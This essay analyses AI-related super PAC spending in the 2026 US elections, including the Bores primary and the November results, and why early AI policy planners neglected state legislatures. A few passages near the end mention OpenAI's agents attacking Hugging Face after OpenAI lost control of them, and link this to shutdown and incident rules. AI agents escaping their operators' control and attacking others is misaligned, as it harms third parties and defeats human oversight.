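Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million in promised funding. Fortune (2025) reported that it planned to support friendly politicians in both parties, at national and state level, and oppose those it thought were holding the industry back. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, who founded the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and his wife Anna gave another $25 million. The Brockmans gave as individuals, though journalists often call this OpenAI's money.

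The network has one super PAC for each party, Think Big for Democrats and American Mission for Republicans. A third, Building the Future, promotes data centres and began advertising only in mid-October. Build American AI, an affiliated nonprofit, runs campaigns against stricter regulation and does not have to name its donors.

The network said in April that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). Tech Influence Watch, a tracker run by the researcher Molly White, found $80.8 million in the super PACs' federal filings. Donations to the nonprofit could explain some of the difference, but outsiders cannot check this. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises The Intercept's finding that the network routed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies. A watchdog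 group alleges that this broke federal disclosure rules.

### Public First and Anthropic's donations

Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Brad Carson, who also runs Americans for Responsible Innovation, founded its central nonprofit, Public First Action, with Chris Stewart, a former Republican congressman from Utah. Like Leading the Future, Public First has a super PAC for each party (Jobs and Democracy for Democrats, Defending Our Values for Republicans) and a third that can support either. The nonprofit said at the end of June that it had raised more than $80 million, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026).

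Anthropic gave Public First Action $20 million in February 2026. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) said the nonprofit would work with politicians who wanted transparency rules for AI developers and opposed preemption unless Congress enacted stronger safeguards. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July. Anthropic (2026) stated that Public First Action could not use either donation to influence any candidate's election, so the $40 million should not be counted in the network's campaign spending.

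The restriction may still matter less than it seems. If Public First Action had planned to spend $20 million of its other donations on public education, it could use Anthropic's money for that and put the other $20 million into elections. It transferred nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy between April and June, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026). The nonprofit does not publish its donors' names, so outsiders cannot tell who provided that money. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave $1 million to the Public First super PAC, and employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave it more than $2 million.

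The networks' policies are closer to each other than their advertising suggests. Leading the Future told CNBC that it supported the version of the RAISE Act that Hochul signed. Carson said preemption would be natural if Congress passed a comprehensive federal law. The networks disagree mainly about how strict a federal law has to be before it replaces state laws.

Despite their reputation as underdogs, the safety groups had spent nearly $28 million by late June, compared with $22 million by the industry's groups, according to figures Rogelberg took from the news site Transformer. But Leading the Future still had $31.5 million at the end of June, while the three Public First super PACs had about $2.1 million between them.

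### Other committees and state races

Several smaller groups also took part. Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire, funded You Can Push Back, which mainly supports AI regulation. Technology workers backed the Guardrails Alliance, which wants strong safety rules and worker protections. The Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative group, ran an advertisement in Kansas that promoted AI and warned against regulation by left-wing Democrats.

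The $79 million total covers only Congress, though states have passed all the frontier AI laws so far. The NPR report *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (Michigan Public, 2026) found that Meta was funding super PACs in Texas and California, and that Google and Meta were jointly backing one focused on California's legislature. Leading the Future also funded a committee supporting Byron Donalds, a Republican, for governor of Florida.

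*The AI Industry's Bid to Buy the 2026 Elections*, an unsigned online tracker, listed two Meta committees with $45 million and $20 million that had spent nothing by late June. If those figures are right, Meta alone had set aside nearly as much as all AI super PACs went on to spend on Congress. A few million dollars can influence a state legislative race much more than a Senate campaign, so the state money deserves more attention.

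### The Alex Bores campaign

Bores, a 35-year-old state assemblyman who had worked for the data company Palantir, entered the race for New York's 12th congressional district in October 2025. The district covers the middle of Manhattan and is so Democratic that the party's primary effectively decides who goes to Congress.

Leading the Future began to target Bores in November, while Hochul was still negotiating over the RAISE Act. One of its early advertisements warned that laws like his would create a "chaotic patchwork of state rules that would crush innovation". According to CNBC, the network opposed Bores largely because he had pushed for the stricter version of the act, so it could later support the signed law and still campaign against him.

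The attack brought money in on his side:

| Who spent or counted | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $8.1 million | Against Bores |
| Public First, in Sataua | About $15 million | For Bores |
| You Can Push Back, in Michigan Public | Nearly $2 million by 22 June | For Bores |
| All pro-safety groups, in Rogelberg | $19 million | For Bores |
| Both main networks, in Sledge | $21.3 million | For and against Bores |

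Going by Sledge's total, Public First spent about $13 million on Bores, slightly less than Sataua's figure. By either figure, far more AI money supported Bores than opposed him. His main opponent, Micah Lasher, received no large sums from AI companies but benefited from $10 million from former mayor Michael Bloomberg. Outside groups spent more than $40 million in all, making this the most expensive House primary of the year.

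On 23 June Lasher won with 39% of the vote. Bores came second, after Leading the Future had spent $8 million to keep him out of Congress. In his victory speech, Lasher told the AI companies, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you." Like Bores, he supported the RAISE Act. He had co-sponsored it and also favoured a pause on building data centres, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026).

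Nathan Calvin, the lawyer who had explained SB 1047's amendments and was now at Encode, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. He thought the backlash to the group's attacks had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of winning. This is plausible, but Bores also had months to campaign and at least $13 million of advertising supporting him, so the attacks can't fully explain his result.

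In an article reproduced by Encode AI, Carson called the result "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory". He argued that his side had shown it could raise money, and that its pressure had led OpenAI to distance itself from Leading the Future. Kovacevich, however, thought Public First had wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation, and had failed.

### The November results

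After the primaries, both networks became cautious. Sledge found that only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October. Rick Claypool of the watchdog group Public Citizen thought the companies had underestimated how much the public disliked data centres and the threat to jobs.

The table lists eleven competitive races with AI money, drawn from Sataua and from White's *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (2026). Some of the spending came during the primaries.

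| Race | AI-related spending | Result |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina, Senate | Leading the Future's network: $4.8 million for Darline Graham (Republican) | Graham lost |
| Michigan, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: just over $1 million for Mike Rogers (Republican) | Rogers lost |
| Maine, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $810,000 for Susan Collins (Republican) | Collins lost |
| Iowa, Senate | Alliance for a Better Future: $171,000 for Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Hinson lost |
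| Kansas, Senate | AI groups: $81,000 for Roger Marshall (Republican) | Marshall lost |
| Nebraska, Senate | Public First: about $270,000 for Pete Ricketts (Republican) | Ricketts won |
| Alabama, 2nd district | Public First: $960,000 for Rhett Marques (Republican) | Marques lost |
| Florida, 25th district | Public First: $857,000 for Scott Singer (Republican). Leading the Future: $260,000 for Jared Moskowitz (Democrat) | Moskowitz won |
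| Montana, 1st district | Leading the Future: $590,000 for Aaron Flint (Republican) | Flint conceded |
| North Carolina, 1st district | Leading the Future: $509,000 for Laurie Buckhout (Republican). Guardrails Alliance: $612,000 against her | Buckhout lost |
| Colorado, 8th district | Public First: $600,000 against Gabe Evans (Republican). You Can Push Back: $977,000 for Manny Rutinel (Democrat) | Rutinel won |

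Party predicts these results much better than AI policy does. Nine of the ten Republicans backed by AI money lost, whether the money came from the industry side or the safety side. Both Democrats backed by AI money won, one with industry money and the other with safety money. In Florida, the safety network backed the losing Republican and the industry network backed the winning Democrat.

Evans's loss in Colorado was the result safety groups had most reason to celebrate, because he had asked the Commerce Department to put the RAISE Act on its list of onerous state laws. But he was a Republican defending a competitive seat in a very good year for Democrats, and might well have lost anyway.

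### Why win rates mislead

A super PAC can look powerful by supporting candidates who are almost certain to win. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) shows how well this works for Fairshake. A spokesman said it had backed winners in 86 of 93 races, or about 92%. By White's count, Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was a clear or likely favourite and 10 of 18 competitive ones. Yet about half of its $154.5 million went to candidates who lost.

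The calculation counts each race once, whether the spending was $50,000 for a safe incumbent or $50 million for a challenger who was sure to lose. Counting dollars instead gives a very different result, including for the AI networks.

| Network and period | Races won | Win rate | Share of money behind winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairshake (crypto), whole election cycle | 86 of 93 | 92% | About 50% |
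| Public First, primaries to early July | 10 of 11 | 91% | About 25–35% |
| Leading the Future, its four races in the November table | 1 of 4 | 25% | 4% |

As of early July, every candidate Public First had backed except Bores had won, by CNBC's count. But $13 million to $15 million of the roughly $20 million it had spent was for Bores. Leading the Future had a better record at that point, with its candidates winning 25 of the 26 primaries held so far.

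Spending totals can also be misleading. Leading the Future's $8.1 million against Bores counts as money on the winning side, even though the winner, Lasher, supports much the same AI rules. Some of the group's losses in the November table involve candidates who had won their primaries, such as Buckhout.

White's best-known totals combine crypto and AI groups. Together they spent $250 million and lost nine of the first twelve competitive races with a known winner, with $74.7 million on the losing side. Crypto groups spent about $170 million of the $250 million, including $64 million on a failed attempt to keep Sherrod Brown of Ohio out of the Senate. The totals therefore mostly reflect crypto spending, and citing them as a defeat for AI exaggerates how much the AI groups risked in November.

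Money spent in safe seats can still be useful, though. In a solidly Republican district, the primary effectively decides who wins the seat. Leading the Future spent $500,000 in one such Texas district for Jessica Steinmann, who won the nomination in March, according to Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026). Trump had also endorsed her, so the money may not have changed the result, but a new member of Congress is likely to remember who helped.

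### What voters were angry about

Many Republicans lost for reasons that had little to do with AI. Vice President Vance blamed the war with Iran (Quarshie, 2026, *Vance blames GOP midterm loss on Iran war*). Yglesias (2026), in *Slow Boring candidates won the midterms*, noted that the country had swung over four points further towards Democrats than public information had suggested. In Texas, Ken Paxton lost a Senate race for which White lists spending by crypto groups but none by AI groups. Voters may have rejected Paxton and Graham for the same reasons.

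AI mattered to some voters, but mostly because of data centres. Chow (2026) found in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that opposition to data centres helped shape key races. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters decided against data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures. Annie Andrews called her opponent, Graham, "Data Center Darline" and beat her by more than four points. AI money may have hurt Graham by making the nickname believable, though she could have lost anyway in such a Democratic year.

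None of this shows that voters were choosing between safety policies. Research by the polling firm Blue Rose, which Rogelberg cites, ranked AI 29th of 39 issues in importance to voters, although it had risen faster than any other.

### How the groups explain their results

Public First called the November results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". This overstates its side's success, since Singer and Marques, two Republicans it had supported, were among those who lost.

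Leading the Future has emphasised its record in primaries. After early wins in North Carolina, Texas and Illinois, its co-strategist Zac Moffatt told Fox News that success had allowed the network to expand its support for "pro-innovation candidates" who wanted a national framework. When Bores lost, Josh Vlasto, the network's other leader, did not publicly take credit. He told Axios that the network would keep backing candidates who wanted national rules "with strong and smart guardrails". According to Stan, by October even OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was saying that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

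The groups' effect on legislators is harder to judge than their effect on elections. Doug Fiefia, whose frontier AI bill in Utah the White House had opposed, won his race for the state senate in June after openly criticising AI super PACs. Andrew Gounardes, Bores's former partner on the RAISE Act, introduced a much stricter successor four months after Bores lost. Both were evidently undeterred, but they were already committed to the issue. A legislator who decided not to write a bill after seeing the $8 million spent against Bores would not appear in any count.

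Leading the Future ended the election with just over $20 million, enough for two more campaigns as large as the one against Bores.

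## Why the early plans missed these venues, and how strategy changed

In 2026 the AI industry's largest political network spent $8.1 million to keep the sponsor of a state AI law out of Congress. Five years earlier, few people planning for advanced AI had given state legislators much thought. Several explanations are plausible, and the early texts and later events support some better than others.

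### A security problem for national governments

Early researchers often treated advanced AI as a question of national power. The *Annual Report 2020* of GovAI, the centre Dafoe led at Oxford, covers topics including strategic assets, national security and antitrust, and AI and China. When Brundage suggested where in government people might study long-term AI policy, his first examples were research agencies for the military and the intelligence services, and the Pentagon's in-house think tank, the Office of Net Assessment, none of which has a state equivalent.

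Much of this view turned out to be right. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted the release of Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software vulnerabilities without human help. CSIS recounts that the White House then considered reviewing the most capable models before release, but settled for a voluntary scheme in June. On 12 June the federal government used export controls, which states cannot impose, to block non-citizens from using Mythos and Fable, another Anthropic model.

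The security view explains why people studied chips and treaties. It does not explain as well why they overlooked states as a source of safety rules for private companies, since a state can require safety tests as easily as Congress can.

The choice of historical examples may have contributed to this oversight. Dafoe's main example was the attempt to control nuclear weapons in 1945 and 1946. Nuclear safety is also the standard example of a field that federal law bars states from regulating, so anyone who used it as a model had little reason to think about California's legislature. Car emissions, which California does regulate, would have given them a reason to consider it.

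### A small circle of experts

Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a field whose members believed a small group of very smart people could prevent disaster. They wanted to work quietly because public or political attention might set off a race to build superintelligence.

The early advice fits this account. Brundage thought research probably had more long-term value than advocacy because there were so few good proposals to promote. He expected, however, that advocacy might eventually become critical. In 2020 GovAI produced 15 academic publications and five op-eds or blog posts.

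It is hard to work quietly in a legislature, because a bill's sponsor has to publish the text, defend it at hearings and collect public support. Opponents can also argue their case at hearings and collect public support. Within a year of its introduction, SB 1047 had drawn ironworkers, investors and eight members of Congress into an argument about catastrophic risk.

Secrecy also became less useful after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and made advanced AI a subject of ordinary conversation. Wiener published his outline for SB 1047 ten months later, which is consistent with this explanation. But some of the same researchers had already worked on the European Union's AI Act, which was also a public legislative process, so a preference for secrecy cannot explain why they paid so much more attention to the EU than to California's legislature.

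### Waiting for Congress

When 80,000 Hours revised its guide to US AI policy in July 2023, it expected governments to create new national and international agencies for AI, and it quoted President Biden calling for new laws and oversight. That expectation was reasonable at the time, since senators from both parties were discussing a licensing system.

80,000 Hours' *The US AI policy landscape* (November 2025) gives three examples of how long Congress has taken to act after a shock. It passed the PATRIOT Act, which expanded government surveillance, about six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. It passed meat safety laws four months after Upton Sinclair published *The Jungle*, a novel about the meat industry. But it took nine years to restrict cigarette advertising after the Surgeon General linked smoking to lung cancer.

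By early December 2026, Congress had enacted no frontier safety law, although almost eight months had passed since Anthropic announced Mythos and more than four since Hugging Face disclosed the attack by OpenAI's agents. The people who expected Congress to act may have been wrong only about the timing, but a strategy that relied on their forecast would have produced no binding American safety rules for frontier models in 2026.

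This explanation fits 2022 to 2024 better than the years before. The earlier texts discuss the executive branch much more than Congress, and they contain little evidence that their authors were counting on a federal statute. In 2022, Siegmann and Anderljung expected the states to act first.

### Whom the planners knew

Brundage's guide includes what he called a nearly comprehensive list of places that did serious research on long-term AI policy. The list, which 80,000 Hours has edited since 2017, consists of the Oxford centre, two centres at Cambridge University, three AI developers (DeepMind, Google Brain and OpenAI), the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, a Washington think tank and a centre at Harvard. None of them specialised in state law.

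When 80,000 Hours announced its original guide to US AI policy on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2019, a reader asked whether similar work in the European Union would also be valuable. The reply was that it probably would be, but few of the very top AI companies were based there. California was a very strong candidate by that standard, but nobody in the exchange mentioned it.

AI safety researchers seem to have lacked colleagues who had worked in a state capitol, which is probably the best explanation for why Washington received so much more attention than the states. The officials and legislative staff whom 80,000 Hours consulted for its 2019 guide were all federal, and the guide recommended the kind of jobs they knew about. Distance was not the obstacle, since OpenAI's office in San Francisco was less than 100 miles from Sacramento and many AI safety researchers lived nearby.

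People in the field also had no state frontier AI bill to work on until 2024, while the European Union had published a draft law in 2021. But the lack of state bills was partly a result of the field overlooking the states. Outside groups often help write state bills, so someone in the field could have offered one to a legislator.

### The compute threshold

Dafoe never expected early plans to predict events. In his 2020 essay, he quoted President Eisenhower's maxim that "plans are useless, but planning is indispensable". He wanted the field to become a "Metropolis" with close ties to computer science, social science and policymaking, not an isolated island. If the field had produced people and ideas that any government could use, overlooking the states would have done little harm. The history of two ideas in the state laws is a fair test of this defence.

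In July 2023, Anderljung, O'Keefe, Brundage and about twenty co-authors argued for regulating frontier models and gave 10^26 operations as an example of a possible threshold. Biden's executive order used the same number that October, and Wiener took it from the order.

In an August 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, Nathan Calvin, who helped draft SB 1047, compared the number to a speed limit. He argued that nobody can prove 65 miles an hour is better than 63, but drivers need to know the limit.

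CSIS calls the order's threshold the reference point for most state bills, and reports that it was also a benchmark for the European Union's negotiators, who chose a lower number for their strictest rules. Each government attached different duties to its threshold:

| Text | Threshold | Main duties above it |
|---|---|---|
| Biden's order, 2023 | 10^26 operations | Tell the federal government about training and safety tests |
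| EU AI Act, 2024 | 10^25 operations | Evaluate models, reduce risks, report incidents, protect against cyberattacks |
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | 10^26 operations and $100 million in computing costs | Write a safety protocol, hire auditors, withhold models that pose an unreasonable risk |
| SB 53, 2025 | 10^26 operations; most duties also require $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents |
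| Great American AI Act, draft of June 2026 | 10^26 operations and $50 million in revenue; most duties from $500 million | Publish a safety framework, report incidents, hire auditors |

Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025. Eight months later, California put the order's compute threshold into a statute. Researchers had suggested the threshold as part of a national system of regulation, and its survival in state law is strong evidence for Dafoe's defence.

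### The safety framework

The safety framework began as a company policy. In September 2023 Anthropic published a document that described dangerous abilities its models might develop and the safeguards each would require. OpenAI and Google DeepMind later published their own versions. In May 2024, leading AI companies, 20 by CSIS's count, promised at an international summit in Seoul to publish such frameworks.

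Calvin described SB 1047 as a way to turn into law the voluntary promises made in Seoul and, earlier, to the White House. But Wiener introduced the bill three months before the Seoul summit, so its original safety protocol cannot have come from the summit. CSIS gives a more convincing account, in which governments and companies developed similar rules at the same time, advised by many of the same people.

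In July 2025 Anthropic made the idea easier to transfer between governments by publishing a proposed transparency framework for the largest developers, which it said legislators could apply "at the federal, state, or international level". Wiener added transparency duties to SB 53 the same month. Anthropic's proposal is close to what Dafoe had recommended, since whichever government acted first could have used it.

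In SB 53, California accepted a weaker commitment than the companies had made in Seoul, in return for the power to enforce it. The companies had promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below the limits they had set. SB 53 does not require that promise. But nobody could fine a company for breaking the Seoul commitments, and compliance was patchy. CSIS cites a tracker by the Midas Project that gave Anthropic a B– and the other leading developers a C or worse.

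### The people behind the bills

Calvin, who had spent a year working in the US Senate, says Wiener became interested in AI risk by talking to people in San Francisco, where it was a common subject at social gatherings. Wiener published his outline and then looked for organisations to help turn it into a detailed bill. The AI safety field therefore influenced the first bill partly because many of its members happened to live in Wiener's district.

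Several people worked on more than one set of rules. Yoshua Bengio supported SB 1047 and, soon after the veto, began chairing a group that helped write the European Union's code of practice for AI developers. Rishi Bommasani, a Stanford researcher, vice-chaired another of the code's groups and co-wrote the report by Newsom's experts. CSIS adds that many of the same civil society groups contributed in both places, and that in some cases the same philanthropists funded them.

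None of the organisations on Brundage's list sponsored SB 1047 or SB 53. The sponsors were mostly newer groups. SB 53 was already law by the time GovAI's researchers worked on the Carnegie report.

Dafoe's defence is therefore about half right. The technical ideas carried over to state work with little difficulty, but the political relationships did not, and other people had to build new ones.

Calvin thought such relationships grow with practice. He compared political capital to a muscle, because a campaign for a bill builds a coalition that remains even if the bill fails. Wiener needed about three attempts to pass a simple change to the law on car break-ins, and two to pass a frontier AI law. If the field had helped a legislator make a first attempt in 2021, the second might have come sooner, although many votes would have been hard to find before ChatGPT.

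### New career advice

In the same interview, Calvin called state policy underrated and said he had found much more opportunity to change policy in the states than in Washington. He thought the California effect could give even a legislator in a state without an AI industry some influence, though a small state would have to ask for less.

By November 2025, 80,000 Hours listed state governments among the five kinds of institution where people could have the most impact on US AI policy, alongside the White House, federal agencies, Congress, and think tanks and advocacy groups. It still thought federal work usually offered greater potential impact. But state legislatures often move faster and have fewer technical staff, so one capable employee can have an unusually large influence. Its later career review, *AI policy in the US government*, adds that state jobs are less competitive and that fewer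 people already work in the field.

This is a change from 2017, when Brundage advised readers to treat most state jobs as a way to gain experience. The job market has also changed. Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* has advertised a senior AI fellowship, paying $120,000 to $150,000, at California's Office of Emergency Services, which receives incident reports under SB 53. Effective Altruism has also listed a full-time fellowship at the California Department of Technology, advising on frontier AI safety until June 2027.

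Both 80,000 Hours guides recommend California, New York, Texas, Florida and Washington, but not Illinois, which has far more people than Washington and in 2026 became the third state to pass a frontier AI law. According to *The $100 Million Tell*, an essay in favour of state campaigns, the Leading the Future network had already made Illinois one of its four target states at its launch, along with California, New York and Ohio. Even people who had learned to take states seriously could not easily tell which one would act next, which supports Dafoe's doubts about detailed plans.

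### Whether funders neglect the states

*The $100 Million Tell* argues that AI safety funders had put their money into fellowships, technical research and white papers, and far too little into passing state laws. It says state transparency rules also help researchers, because they force companies to disclose information that researchers need.

The essay proposes small teams that move between states. Each team would have a director, a policy analyst, a communications specialist who knows the local press, and perhaps an organiser. It would hire an established lobbying firm for access to legislators, and share its website, legal templates, and training materials with teams elsewhere.

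Such a team would be cheap by the standards of 2026. If four employees cost $150,000 each and the lobbying firm $200,000, the total would be $800,000 a year. The $13 million or more that Public First spent on Alex Bores's campaign for Congress could have paid for teams in four states for about four years. These salaries and fees are illustrative, but the team would still be cheap by comparison if they were much higher.

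Funders may have begun to agree, at least about politics in general. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* cites a February 2026 survey in which AI safety leaders named advocacy, policy and governance as top priorities. People at AI companies have also donated directly to the politicians who wrote state laws. Anthropic employees had given $186,000 to Bores and more than $110,000 to Wiener, according to Transformer's *AI safety’s ‘hard money’ may be its secret weapon in the midterms*. But both men were running for Congress, so the money rewarded their past work as state legislators and did not fund further work in state legislatures.

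Some groups have expanded their state work. *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (Washington Examiner, 2026) reported that Encode and the Secure AI Project campaigned for AI laws in Republican-controlled Nebraska, Tennessee and Utah. As the headline shows, a national group can supply a Republican legislator with a well-drafted bill, but opponents can then describe it as an import from the other party. A local director with local allies, as the essay proposes, would give opponents less basis for that claim.

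### A temporary or lasting venue

The main objection to investing in state politics is that Congress could pass a law overriding state rules, which could undo years of work at once. 80,000 Hours recommends states such as California only on the assumption that state legislation "remains feasible".

Some supporters of state laws would welcome a federal replacement. Calvin said it would be much better to regulate frontier AI nationally, and that it would be great if Congress overrode SB 1047 with a uniform standard. He supported the state bill because he did not expect Congress to act soon. On this view, supporters of a state law should be willing to give it up for a good enough federal one.

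The Great American AI Act, with its three-year ban on state laws about model development, tested that willingness in June 2026. Anton Leicht, who writes about AI policy, thought the draft's safety gains were unmistakable and criticised prominent safety groups for rejecting it so forcefully. If state laws are valuable partly as something to trade, advocates who refuse every trade waste that value. Those groups may have bargained well, because Trahan later dropped the override of state laws. But Obernolte, her Republican partner, has not joined the new version, so it is too early to say whether the groups gained anything by holding out.

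Even a temporary state law can shape the federal law that replaces it. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* noted that the June draft borrowed heavily from the three state laws, including California's deadlines for reporting incidents.

The draft also fixed a mistake in the state laws by dropping their requirement that an event cause actual harm before it could count as a critical safety incident. OpenAI's loss of control over the agents that attacked Hugging Face would probably have qualified under the draft, although nobody was hurt. Congressional staff could improve the definition because they had three state laws to work from. But the draft's ban would have fallen hardest on those same laws, as the Future of Privacy Forum pointed out. The states would have lost the power to write further rules of this kind, although most of the draft's rules came from their laws.

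That loss would matter because states keep trying policies that Congress might later want. In an analysis that ended in June 2026, CSIS found that the newer state bills had all dropped SB 1047's requirement for a way to shut models down, and concluded that the idea had little support. In November, after the attack on Hugging Face, California's agencies recommended a verified shutdown mechanism. Under a federal ban on new state laws, only Congress could have passed a law requiring one.

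For someone choosing a job, the answer depends on which of her skills and contacts would still be useful if Congress acts. 80,000 Hours considers state government good training for federal work, but warns that local contacts may be of little use elsewhere. An aide who had helped write California's reporting rules could have been very useful in Washington in June 2026, when congressional staff were adapting them, but her friendship with the chair of a Sacramento committee would have helped her much less.
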